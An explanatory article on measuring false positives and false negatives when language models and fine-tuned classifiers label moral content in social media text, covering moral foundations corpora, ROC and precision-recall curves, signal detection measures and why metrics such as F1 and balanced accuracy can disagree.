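# False positives and false negatives when language models label moral text

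## What does it mean to label moral text, and what errors can a labeller make?

Labelling moral text means reading a piece of writing, usually a short one such as a tweet or a forum comment, and recording whether it expresses a moral concern and, if so, what kind. Social scientists use these labels to study how moral language relates to charitable donations, violent protest and the spread of messages online. People can label a few thousand texts by hand, but they need a program to label millions, increasingly a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Any labeller, human or machine, can flag a text that has no moral content (a false positive) or miss a text that has some (a false negative).

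Much of this research sorts moral concerns by moral foundations theory, which the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues have developed since 2004 to explain why moral judgements are alike across cultures in some ways and differ in others. The theory traces moral judgement to a handful of intuitions, the foundations, to which different groups give different weight. In the United States, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives value all five foundations about equally. Each foundation has a virtue and a vice, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal, and many studies merge the two into one label. Skorski and Landowska (2025), in *Beyond Human Judgment*, give an example post for each foundation:

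| Foundation | Concern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting others from suffering | "My heart breaks seeing children separated from families at the border" |
| Fairness | Equal treatment, justice, rights | "Everyone deserves equal access to healthcare regardless of income" |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "Stand with our troops - they sacrifice everything for our freedom" |
| Authority | Respect for leaders, law and tradition | "Respect your elders and follow traditional values that built this nation" |
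| Sanctity (or purity) | Keeping body and sacred things from defilement | "Marriage is sacred and should be protected from secular corruption" |

*Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus* (Hoover, Portillo-Wightman and colleagues, 2020) defines the task as determining which categories of moral values, if any, are relevant to a document. The labeller does not have to decide whether the writer is right. An annotator who finds the sentence about marriage bigoted should still label it sanctity. A dry police report on a stabbing may express no moral concern, although nearly every reader would condemn the stabbing. Researchers who also want annotators to judge whether the writer is right have to ask them separately, and people often disagree in these judgments. In *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of "cancelling", annotators agreed moderately on the stance of a text (0.501 on Krippendorff's alpha,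 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but much less on acceptability (0.222).

Several related tasks are also called moral labelling, and a text can be positive for one and negative for another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values is broader than the moral foundations because it includes aims that need not be moral, such as achievement and pleasure. In ValueEval'23, a public competition, research teams built programs to find the values behind an argument. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025) use a narrower category in *The Moralization Corpus*. They count a passage as a moralization only if it invokes a moral value to support a demand, which may be implicit. They contrast two German passages that both mention child poverty. The first attacks a mayor for keeping silent about it while promoting prestige projects, and calls for politicians to answer for their mistakes.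 The second reports that researchers collected data on the subject. Only the first is a moralization, so a program that labels passages by the words "child poverty" would produce a false positive on the second.

Hate speech, an attack on people for the group they belong to, overlaps with moral language less than one might expect. Hoover and colleagues had annotators label 4,961 tweets containing words from a lexicon of hateful and offensive terms, and the majority found no moral content in 4,452 of them. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a multilingual dataset, links hate speech labels with moral labels so that researchers can study them together.

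### Three corpora

To count a labeller's errors, researchers need texts that people have already labelled. Studies of moral foundations rely heavily on three collections.

Hoover and colleagues built the Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus (MFTC) from 35,108 tweets on seven topics: All Lives Matter, Black Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests over the death of Freddie Gray, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. At least three trained undergraduates independently labelled each tweet for the virtue and vice of each foundation, or marked it as nonmoral. Hoover and colleagues describe 13 annotators, ten of them on the liberal side of the political scale, but later users of the data count 23. Moral tweets were too scarce for random sampling even on these topics, so the team scored tweets by how closely their wording resembled seed words for each of the ten virtues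 and vices, took the 500 highest-scoring tweets for each, and added 500 with scores around zero.

A small group of trained coders labelled the 17,886 comments in the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus (MFRC), which come from 12 forums on US politics, French politics and everyday moral life. The coders could choose "thin morality" for a comment that voices moral concern without a clear foundation. In *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2024) count such comments as negative for all five foundations. If a program labels one as fairness, for example, that counts as a false positive, even though the coders saw moral concern in the comment.

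The third collection consists of the news articles used to build the extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD), a list of words weighted by their association with each foundation. Psychonomic Society's *The Extended Moral Foundations Dictionary* reports over 500 participants and almost 1,000 articles. Each participant received an article and one assigned foundation, and highlighted the passages that reflected it. Researchers have since split the articles in different ways. Nguyen and colleagues worked with about 34,000 sentences, and Skorski and Landowska with 54,867 segments. Highlighting produces looser labels than a separate decision on every text, because a neutral sentence inside a highlighted passage counts as moral, and participants may have missed some of the sentences they didn't highlight.

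| Corpus | Texts | Annotators | Agreement (PABAK) across foundations | Share of texts with loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFTC | 35,108 tweets | 13 or 23 trained students | 0.52 to 0.71 | 31.1% |
| MFRC | 17,886 Reddit comments | 6 trained coders | 0.64 to 0.83 | 11.1% |
| eMFD news | 34,000 to 55,000 segments | 654 crowd workers | 0.33 to 0.44 | 24.4% |

The agreement figures are from Skorski and Landowska. For a yes-or-no question, PABAK (prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa) is twice the share of judgements that agree, minus one. A PABAK of 0.62 therefore means that annotators agree 81% of the time, and 0.33 means that they agree about two-thirds of the time. The loyalty shares are from Nguyen and colleagues, who counted a text as positive if at least one annotator had marked it.

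### Scores and yes-or-no answers

Two kinds of program do most of the automatic labelling. One is the fine-tuned classifier, a general language model, usually a small one, that researchers train further on thousands of labelled examples. Mformer, which Nguyen and colleagues made by training the model RoBERTa on all three corpora, consists of five such classifiers, one per foundation. Each converts a text into a list of 768 numbers, applies a final set of trained weights to that list, and returns a score between 0 and 1. The user sets a threshold, and any score above it counts as a yes.

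A prompted LLM gets instructions instead of training examples. Skorski and Landowska tell the model that it is an expert in moral psychology and ask it to mark each foundation true if the text expresses moral values from it, and false if not. The model returns five yes-or-no answers. Because these come without scores, the researcher has no threshold to adjust and gets a single pair of error rates for that model and prompt. When they compared LLMs with fine-tuned classifiers in *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025), Skorski and Landowska could summarise the classifiers' performance over all thresholds, but had to leave that column blank for the LLMs.

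### Counting the errors

Suppose that a labeller reads 1,000 comments, of which 100 appeal to loyalty. It finds 70 of those 100, and it also flags 90 of the 900 comments that make no such appeal. A table of these invented counts is a confusion matrix:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appeals to loyalty | 70 (true positives) | 30 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Does not appeal to loyalty | 90 (false positives) | 810 (true negatives) | 900 |
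| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

All the basic measures of error come from these four cells.

| Measure | Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (FPR) | What share of the texts without loyalty does the labeller flag? | 90 / 900 | 10% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | What share of the texts with loyalty does it miss? | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | What share of the texts with loyalty does it find? | 70 / 100 | 70% |
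| Precision | What share of the flagged texts do appeal to loyalty? | 70 / 160 | 44% |
| F1 | What is the harmonic mean of precision and recall? | 2 × 0.4375 × 0.70 / (0.4375 + 0.70) | 0.54 |
| Balanced accuracy | What is the mean of the TPR and the true negative rate? | (70% + 90%) / 2 | 80% |

More than half of the flagged comments are mistakes, even though the FPR is only 10%, because the 10% applies to 900 comments and the 70% recall to only 100. Balanced accuracy is 80% because it gives the two groups equal weight. F1 is much lower because it leaves out the 810 true negatives. Plain accuracy, the share of all comments labelled correctly, is a poor guide here. This labeller scores 88%, while one that never flagged anything would score 90% despite missing every comment that expresses loyalty.

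### Why moral text is a hard case

Precision is low partly because each moral foundation is rare. In *Learning Moral Diversity*, Ren, Mitchell and Roughan (2026) count each foundation in only 9% to 20% of the individual annotations in the MFTC, even though Hoover and colleagues chose tweets likely to be moral. Each foundation should be rarer still in an unfiltered stream of posts. If only 20 of the 1,000 invented comments appealed to loyalty, the same labeller with the same FPR and FNR would flag 14 of them correctly and 98 others wrongly, and its precision would drop from 44% to 12.5%.

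Rarity also makes it difficult to measure how well human annotators agree. For the virtue of loyalty in the MFTC's hate speech topic, PABAK is 0.90, but Fleiss's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.11. The majority marked loyalty in just 47 of the topic's 4,961 tweets. Two annotators who each marked 1% of tweets at random would agree on 98% of them, nearly always because neither had marked the tweet. The high PABAK therefore mostly reflects agreement about tweets with no loyalty in them, and annotators seldom agreed on the few tweets that might contain it. Kappa for the same label is 0.64 in the Black Lives Matter topic, where loyalty is about ten times as common.

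Moral cues are also often indirect. Hoover and colleagues' coding guide includes a message whose writer threatens to murder a dog because it is too cute. Read literally, the message concerns harm, but no sensible reader would take it that way. Another example calls everything going on with abortion "reprehensible". The statement is plainly moral, but a secular liberal might mean an assault on women's rights (fairness) and a conservative Christian might mean abortion itself (sanctity), and the annotator usually knows nothing about the author. Hoover and colleagues advise annotators to rely mainly on explicit signals and to infer intent only when the inference is strongly defensible. They also advise some caution in adding second labels, to avoid inflating the frequency of any one moral concern. These rules are reasonable for keeping annotators consistent, but annotators who follow them will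 leave some veiled moral appeals unmarked. A program that detects such an appeal is then scored as making a false positive.

Even trained readers miss moralizations on a first pass. In Becker and colleagues' corpus, two annotators with a background in linguistics reached a kappa of 0.71 on whether a passage was a moralization, which is high for this field. Experts later rechecked the test passages labelled neutral and found 278 more moralizations.

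Much of the disagreement comes from habit rather than carelessness. Ren and colleagues found that some MFTC annotators apply moral labels freely and others sparingly, and that the same person can be generous with one foundation and strict with another. To test whether these habits are regular enough to predict, they fine-tuned one classifier on the text alone and a second on the text and the annotator's identity, so that it could learn how each person tends to label. On tweets outside the training data, the second classifier predicted individual annotations with an average F1 of 72.8 out of 100, compared with 62.6 for the first. Annotators agreed least on authority, loyalty and purity, and the gain was on average larger for these foundations.

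Error rates depend on whose labels serve as the reference. Nguyen and colleagues count a tweet as expressing loyalty if at least one annotator marked it that way. By that count, 31.1% of the MFTC's tweets express loyalty, but only 13.6% of the individual annotations mark it. Together, these figures imply that, on average, fewer than two of the three or four annotators marked loyalty in a "loyalty" tweet. A program that doesn't label such a tweet as loyalty commits a false negative under this count, but would often be correct under a majority vote. Hoover and colleagues accept that there is no objective standard for deciding which labels are right, and that consensus within some group of people is the closest substitute.

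## How does a threshold trade one error for the other?

Suppose a fine-tuned classifier scores ten texts. Four of them have moral content and score 0.9, 0.8, 0.55 and 0.3. The other six do not, and score 0.7, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. At a threshold of 0.6, the classifier flags two of the four moral texts and one of the six others, for a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 17%. If the user lowers the threshold to 0.25, the classifier flags all four moral texts but also three of the others, which raises the TPR to 100% and the FPR to 50%.

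Lowering a threshold can add flags but never removes any. New flags on moral texts reduce the FNR, and new flags on other texts raise the FPR. No threshold labels all ten texts correctly, because the moral text at 0.3 scores below three texts without moral content. In the table below, each row lowers the threshold past one more text.

| Lowest flagged score | Is that text moral? | TPR (recall) | FPR | Precision |
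|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | Yes | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | No | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 0.55 | Yes | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| 0.5 | No | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 0.4 | No | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | Yes | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.2 | No | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 0.1 | No | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 0.05 | No | 100% | 100% | 40% |

### ROC, precision-recall and DET curves

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the FPR column on the horizontal axis and the TPR column on the vertical axis. It starts in the lower left corner, where the classifier flags nothing. As the threshold falls, each moral text flagged moves the curve up by a quarter of the height, and each other text flagged moves it right by a sixth of the width. Here the curve rises halfway up the left edge, moves one step right, rises to 75%, moves two steps right, rises to the top, and then runs to the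 upper right corner, where the classifier flags everything. A perfect classifier's curve would go straight up the left edge and then across the top. Random scores would on average produce the diagonal from lower left to upper right.

The area under this curve, the AUC, is the fraction of pairs in which a moral text scores higher than a non-moral one. Four moral texts and six others make 24 pairs. The moral texts at 0.9 and 0.8 outscore all six others, the one at 0.55 outscores five, and the one at 0.3 outscores three, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, halving every score would leave it unchanged, although the classifier would then flag nothing at a threshold of 0.6. A high AUC therefore does not mean that the threshold in use is sensible.

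A precision-recall curve uses the same rows but replaces the FPR with precision. As the threshold drops, recall never falls, while precision can move either way. In the table, precision falls to 67% and then rises to 75%. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, recommend this plot for data in which positives are rare. With 2,000 negative texts, 20 extra false positives raise the FPR by one percentage point, which hardly shows on an ROC curve. If the collection has only 20 positive texts, the same 20 false positives can halve precision.

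The detection error trade-off (DET) curve comes from research on speech. In *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance* (1997), Martin, Doddington and colleagues evaluated programs that recognise speakers and languages, and found that the ROC curves of good systems bunched together in the upper left corner. They plotted the FNR against the FPR instead, so that both axes show errors and the best systems lie at the lower left. They also stretched the axes by converting each percentage to a normal deviate, z, which is the position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, that has that percentage of the area below it. The z of 50% is 0, and those of 16%, 2.3% and 0.13% are about −1, −2 and −3. On these axes, cutting the FPR from 2.3% to 0.13% moves a point as far as cutting it from 50% to 16%. The stretching matters less for moral text than for speech, because error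 rates for moral text are mostly in the tens of percent. Skórski and Landowska nevertheless draw all three plots in *The Moral Gap*, following Tom Fawcett's 2006 introduction to ROC analysis for the first.

Prevalence affects only the precision-recall curve. When appeals to loyalty became rarer in the earlier example, precision dropped from 44% to 12.5% although the TPR and FPR stayed the same. The ROC curve, the DET curve and the AUC depend only on those two rates, so they would not have changed either.

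The 2026 paper *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* raises a more basic objection to ROC curves in medicine. A doctor choosing a treatment knows the prediction and needs the chance of illness given that prediction. The TPR and FPR start from whether the patient is ill, which is exactly what the doctor does not know. A researcher about to read a pile of flagged comments is in the same position, and should look at precision. The ROC rates are still useful to someone who wants to apply a labeller to a new collection, because together with the prevalence p they determine what precision will be there:

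precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

This only works if the texts within each class are about as difficult as before, and often they are not. Most posts on a social platform are as plainly harmless as "Happy birthday!", and Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fairness On The Ground*, an account of how Facebook checks its systems, that such posts lower the FPR without improving the decisions that matter. If we add six birthday greetings, all scoring 0.01, to the ten texts, the classifier still makes the same three false positives at a threshold of 0.25, but its FPR halves to 25% and its AUC rises to 0.92. Its precision does not change. The FPR rises when a labeller is tested on greetings and then used on angry political threads, so an FPR measured on one corpus is at best a rough guide to the FPR on another.

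### When one labeller beats another

One operating point dominates another if it has a lower rate of one error and no higher rate of the other. In the table, the threshold just below 0.55 dominates the threshold of 0.6 because the FPR is 17% at both, but the lower threshold finds three moral texts instead of two. With so few texts, that difference could be luck. If it held on a large sample, a user would have no reason to stay at 0.6.

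The same comparison works between labellers. These are the error rates that Skórski and Landowska found when four LLMs, all released in 2024 or 2025, marked Reddit comments for care with the same simple prompt:

| Model | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 25.5% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15.5% | 35.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 31.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.7% | 47.7% |

Both Sonnet models do better than Haiku 3.5 on both kinds of error. Sonnet 4 misses fewer comments that express care than Sonnet 3.7 does, but it wrongly flags more. In 1,000 comments of which 100 express care, Sonnet 4 would produce about four more true positives than Sonnet 3.7 and about 33 more false positives. If 500 of the comments expressed care, it would produce roughly 20 more of each. Which Sonnet model is better therefore depends on how common care is in the comments and how much each kind of error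 matters to the user.

GPT-4o-mini looks like another case of this kind, with the lowest FPR and the highest FNR, but it also separates the two kinds of comment less well than Sonnet 3.7. Davis and Goadrich note that a user can reach any point on the straight line between two labellers on an ROC plot by flipping a weighted coin for each text to decide which labeller to follow. One of the two can be a "labeller" that never flags anything. A user who discarded a random 12% of Sonnet 3.7's flags would therefore lower its FPR to GPT-4o-mini's 13.7% and still find 57% of the care comments, while GPT-4o-mini finds 52%. Few researchers would want to discard flags at random, but the comparison shows that GPT-4o-mini's low FPR comes from flagging less.

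Davis and Goadrich proved that, on a given dataset, if one classifier's curve is never below another's in the ROC plot, it is also never below it in the precision-recall plot, and vice versa. The choice of plot can therefore change which classifier looks better only when the curves cross.

When curves cross, the AUC can hide a difference that matters to the user. Call the classifier from the ten-text example A, and suppose that a classifier B gives its highest score to a text without moral content, its next four scores to the four moral texts, and its lowest five to the rest. B also gets 20 of the 24 pairs right, so both have an AUC of 0.83. But A can find two moral texts without a false positive, while B can't find any. If the user tolerates one false positive, A finds three moral texts and B finds all four. A is therefore the better choice for someone collecting clear examples of moral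 language for close reading, while B is better for someone who has annotators check every flag and wants to miss as few moral texts as possible.

The gap can be much wider when positives are rare. Davis and Goadrich constructed two curves for a dataset of 20 positive and 2,000 negative examples, with AUCs of 0.813 and 0.875. The order reverses in the precision-recall plot, where the areas are 0.514 and 0.038. The classifier with the lower AUC ranks more than half of the positives near the top, so its first flags are mostly right. The other classifier does better further down the ranking, at thresholds that also flag hundreds of negatives.

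### One answer, one point

A prompted LLM's yes-or-no answers give only one pair of error rates, which is a single point in the ROC plot. That point doesn't show how the errors would trade off if the model were stricter or more lenient. For example, the loyalty labeller from the earlier confusion matrix has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10%. The only other constraint on a ROC curve through this point is that it never slopes downwards. The curve could stay at a TPR of 0% up to an FPR of 10%, then jump to 70% and stay there until the right edge, for an AUC of 0.63. It could also start at 70% and jump to 100% just after the point, for an AUC of 0.97.

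Researchers sometimes join the point to the lower left and upper right corners with straight lines and call the result a curve. A user can reach any pair of error rates on these lines by discarding some of the LLM's flags at random, which moves the point towards the lower left, or by randomly flagging some texts the LLM didn't flag, which moves it towards the upper right. Any labeller whose point falls below the lines is therefore worse for a user who cares only about the two error rates.

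The area under the lines, however, is (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, which is balanced accuracy. For the loyalty labeller it is 0.80, as before, and calling it an AUC adds no information. Comparing it with the AUC of a classifier that returns scores is also unfair, because the classifier's AUC includes the extra area where its curve rises above such lines. Classifier A has an AUC of 0.83, but it would get only 0.67 if someone recorded only its answers at a threshold of 0.6. Skórski and Landowska write that the LLMs' "curves" lie inside those of the fine-tuned classifiers, but the comparison is sound only as a check of whether each LLM's point falls below the classifier's curve at the same FPR.

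Joining points on a precision-recall plot with straight lines gives the wrong curve. Discarding flags at random lowers recall but leaves precision about the same, so the curve is flat to the left of a known point. Adding flags at random makes precision fall along a curve, not a straight line. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 433 positives, 56,164 negatives and one known point, at 2% recall and 100% precision. Drawing straight lines from that point to the edges of the plot gives an area of 0.50, but the correct area is 0.031.

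Martin and colleagues avoided the problem by requiring every speech system to submit both a score and a yes-or-no decision for each recording. They could then mark the decisions as a point on the system's curve and see how close the system's threshold was to the best one, given the evaluation's penalties for each kind of error. Researchers can do something similar with some LLMs by reading the probability that the model assigns to each possible answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B, an open LLM that labelled 1.25 million news comments for toxicity. With the threshold at a probability of one half, Qwen flagged 57.0% of the comments as toxic. Human raters had flagged 7.6%, and Yue and Vance could match that share by raising the threshold. From yes-or-no answers alone, they could have seen that Qwen flagged far more comments than the raters did, but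 not how well it would do with a stricter threshold.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory can get more out of a single point, but it requires an assumption. Psychologists developed it in the 1940s and 1950s to study people such as radar operators, who had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft. In the theory, each case gives judges some amount of evidence, and they say yes when the evidence exceeds their own threshold. Bakalar and colleagues apply it to people who label posts for bullying. Like a prompted LLM, these labellers answer yes or no and cannot report their threshold as a number, so the researchers infer it from how often each labeller disagrees with an expert.

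The theory assumes that the evidence follows one bell curve for texts without the moral content and another, further to the right, for texts with it. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the judge's threshold relative to the midpoint between them. With z as defined for the DET curve, both follow from the two rates:

d' = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

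c = −0.5 × [z(TPR) + z(FPR)]

For the loyalty labeller, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, so d' is 0.52 + 1.28 = 1.80 and c is −0.5 × (0.52 − 1.28) = 0.38. A d' of 0 would mean that the labeller flags both kinds of text equally often. A positive c means that it is biased against flagging text, which occurs exactly when the FNR is higher than the FPR. Here the FNR is 30% and the FPR is 10%.

Applying the formulas to the four LLMs' error rates for care separates differences in sensitivity (d') from differences in reluctance to say yes (c). Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 have almost the same sensitivity (d' of 1.38 and 1.35), but Sonnet 3.7 is more reluctant to say yes (c of 0.33 against 0.20). Haiku 3.5 is about as ready to say yes as Sonnet 4 (c of 0.21), but its d' is only 0.90. A lower threshold or a more permissive prompt might bring Sonnet 3.7 close to Sonnet 4's error rates, but for Haiku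 3.5 it would only trade false negatives for false positives.

An average of the two error rates can hide which error a model tends to make. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, describe two LLMs tested on whether they should call an external tool, such as a search function. Their balanced accuracies are 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely calls the tool even when it should, while Phi-3.5-mini calls it in most cases, including many where it should not. Dong and colleagues also warn that the criterion c depends on the mix of examples in each test, so a c of 0.33 on both Reddit comments and tweets need not reflect the same readiness to label text as moral.

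The formulas also assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are, d' stays the same wherever the judge puts the threshold, and it converts directly to an AUC. For the loyalty labeller that AUC would be 0.90, compared with the 0.80 from joining its point to the corners with straight lines. Martin and colleagues explain how to check the assumption when scores are available. Bell-shaped scores make the DET curve a straight line, and equal widths give it a slope of −1.

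LLMs do not always meet this condition. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) examined how well four small LLMs' confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones on trivia questions. With z(TPR) plotted against z(FPR), the points fell close to straight lines, as the theory predicts, but the slopes ran from 0.78 to 1.18, and only one model's slope was close to 1. Cacioli's earlier paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), found slopes as low as 0.52, but it used an automatic scorer that marked many correct answers wrong. Judging confidence in trivia answers is a different task from recognising moral language, so these slopes show that the assumption can fail, but not how far off it is for moral text.

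Suppose that the loyalty labeller had scores and a line with a slope of 0.78. Its d' is 1.8 at its present FPR of 10%, but it would be 2.0 at a strict threshold with an FPR of 2% and 1.6 at a lenient one with an FPR of 30%. A researcher who measured d' at those two thresholds without knowing that the scores came from the same model could easily conclude that one labeller was better than the other. Cacioli uses a corrected index, d_a, which stays constant along the line. It is the line's intercept multiplied by √(2 / (1 + s²)), where s is the slope.

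Bakalar and colleagues add that two bell curves may be the wrong model if a collection consists of obvious violations, obviously harmless posts and a separate group of ambiguous ones. Moral text may well fit that description, since annotators often disagree about it. Checking requires scores, or at least several operating points for the same labeller. The slope can't be calculated from one pair of error rates, so anyone who calculates d' from an LLM's yes-or-no answers has to assume that the curves are equally wide.

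## Why can a classifier improve on one metric and get worse on another?

Metrics such as F1 and balanced accuracy weight false positives and false negatives differently, so a change that reduces one kind of error and increases the other can raise one metric and lower another. This happened when Skórski and Landowska gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a longer prompt for labelling the tweets in the MFTC. As well as scoring the model on each of the five foundations, they scored it on a label called "any", which is positive if a tweet expresses at least one foundation. On that label, the longer prompt cut the FNR from 15.5% to 4.2% but doubled the FPR from 32.1% to 64.3%. F1 rose from 0.876 to 0.901, while balanced accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.66.

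Skórski and Landowska report the error rates, precision and F1, but not balanced accuracy or prevalence. Balanced accuracy follows from the error rates. Solving the previous section's precision formula for p gives a prevalence of about 79% with either prompt. Prevalence is this high because a tweet counts as positive if even one annotator marks one foundation. The table below shows what these rates mean for 1,000 tweets, of which 790 are moral. Only the F1 scores for the two prompts are published, and the rest are calculated from the published rates.

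| | Simple prompt | Longer prompt | Flagging every tweet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral tweets flagged (of 790) | 668 | 757 | 790 |
| Other tweets flagged (of 210) | 67 | 135 | 210 |
| F1 | 0.876 | 0.901 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Macro-F1 (mean F1 of the two classes) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Matthews correlation (MCC) | 0.48 | 0.41 | undefined |
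| Cohen's kappa | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0 |

The last column is for a program that flags every tweet without reading it. Its F1 is 2p / (1 + p), or 0.88, which is slightly higher than Sonnet's with the simple prompt. Even an F1 as high as 0.901 is only about 0.02 better than this program's score on this label.

### What an extra flag is worth

F1 equals twice the true positives, divided by the number of flagged texts plus the number of moral texts. Suppose a labeller flags k more texts and h of them are moral. The numerator grows by 2h and the denominator by k, so F1 rises if 2h / k is greater than the old F1. This happens when the share of extra flags that are correct, h / k, is more than half the old F1.

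With the longer prompt, Sonnet flagged a net 157 more tweets per 1,000, and 89 of them, or 57%, were moral. F1 rises if more than 44% of the extra flags are correct (half the old F1), and accuracy rises if more than 50% are, so both rose. Balanced accuracy fell because it rises only if more than 79% are correct, which is the prevalence of moral tweets. This threshold is higher because each extra moral tweet adds 1/790 to the TPR, while each extra false positive adds 1/210 to the FPR, so a false positive lowers balanced accuracy 3.8 times as much as a true positive raises it.

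Signal detection theory leads to a similar conclusion if the equal-width assumption holds. Between the two prompts, d' changed only from 1.48 to 1.36, but the criterion moved from −0.28 to −1.05. The longer prompt mostly made Sonnet more likely to label a tweet positive, and F1 rose because that label is usually right when 79% of the tweets are positive.

If each prompt had kept its error rates, the longer prompt would have lowered F1 at any prevalence below about 68%. The Reddit comments in the same study are an approximate test of this. Their prevalence is about 57%, the longer prompt changed Sonnet's error rates in much the same way, and F1 fell from 0.777 to 0.760.

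### The same error rates on a rarer label

A single foundation is much rarer than moral content of any kind. The next table keeps the loyalty labeller's FPR of 10% and FNR of 30% from the first section and changes only how common loyalty is.

| | Prevalence 45% | Prevalence 18% | Prevalence 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 85% | 61% | 27% |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.66 |
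| MCC | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Accuracy | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Accuracy of never flagging | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| F1 of always flagging | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

As loyalty becomes rarer, accuracy rises because the labeller correctly labels 90% of the texts without loyalty but only 70% of those with it, and texts without loyalty make up a growing share of the total. Precision falls, as in the earlier examples, which lowers F1.

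F1 scores from different corpora are therefore hard to compare. By the inclusive rule, loyalty appears in 31.1% of MFTC tweets and 11.1% of MFRC comments. With the same error rates on both, the loyalty labeller would score an F1 of 0.73 on the tweets and 0.56 on the comments. Someone who saw only these scores might conclude that loyalty is harder to recognise on Reddit.

Prevalence can also change which of two labellers has the higher F1. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *What Is the Optimal Ranking Score Between Precision and Recall?*, worked out the lines of equal F1 in the ROC plot. On a given dataset, their result means that F1 ranks labellers by

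TPR / (FPR + p / (1 − p))

At a prevalence of 79%, p / (1 − p) is 3.8. The FPR can add at most 1 to that, so the F1 ranking depends mainly on the TPR. At a prevalence of 5%, p / (1 − p) is 0.05, so the F1 ranking is close to a ranking by TPR / FPR, which is the same as a ranking by precision. F1 therefore behaves more like recall when a label is common and more like precision when it is rare.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a case that is almost the reverse of Sonnet's. Two programs were used to detect policy violations in 1,000 chatbot responses, 8.3% of which contained one. The first program found 76% of the violations, with an FPR of 15%. The second flagged fewer responses and found 57% of the violations, with an FPR of 8%. The second program has higher F1, macro-F1 and accuracy, but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75). The first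 program raised 80 more flags, of which 16 (20%) were correct. That 20% is below half of the second program's F1, which would be 24%, but well above the prevalence of 8.3%.

Collot and colleagues consider the generous program better because they want to compare how often different chatbots break the rules. If a labeller's error rates are the same for every group, the difference it measures between two groups is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR, and balanced accuracy increases with TPR − FPR. In their simulations, choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best of three labellers 75% of the time, compared with 62% for F1. But they drew each labeller's TPR and FPR at random between 0 and 1, so about half of the simulated labellers were worse than chance, and the gap may be smaller among labellers good enough to use. A researcher who has to read every flagged text could reasonably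 choose the strict program, since the generous one produces 64 more false positives to find 16 more violations.

### What each metric leaves out

| Metric | What raises it | What it leaves out | Does it change with prevalence if the error rates stay the same? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Any additional correct answer | Which class the errors fall in | Yes |
| F1 | Finding more positives, flagging fewer negatives | True negatives | Yes |
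| Macro-F1 | A higher F1 in any class or label, however rare | How common each class or label is | Yes |
| Balanced accuracy | A higher TPR or a lower FPR | The number of texts in each class, and so precision | No |
| MCC | A stronger correlation between the labeller's answers and the reference labels | Which of the two errors is more common | Yes |
| Kappa | Agreement with the reference labels beyond what chance would produce | Which of the two errors is more common | Yes |
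| AUC | Ranking positives above negatives | The threshold in use | No |

Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) show in *Performance metrics in machine learning* that true negatives can change MCC greatly without changing F1. They kept 90 true positives, 10 false negatives and 10 false positives, and raised the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. F1 stayed at 0.90, while MCC rose from −0.10 to 0.90. F1 also depends on which class counts as positive. In another example, swapping the two classes changed F1 from 0.727 to 0.984 though the answers were the same, and MCC stayed at 0.715. For Sonnet, F1 on the "not moral" class fell from 0.60 to 0.47 with the longer prompt, so whether F1 improved depends on which class counts as positive.

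MCC, like kappa, corrects for agreement expected by chance. The two scale the result differently, but their values are often close. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, points out that an additional error can sometimes raise either score. This cannot happen with accuracy or balanced accuracy.

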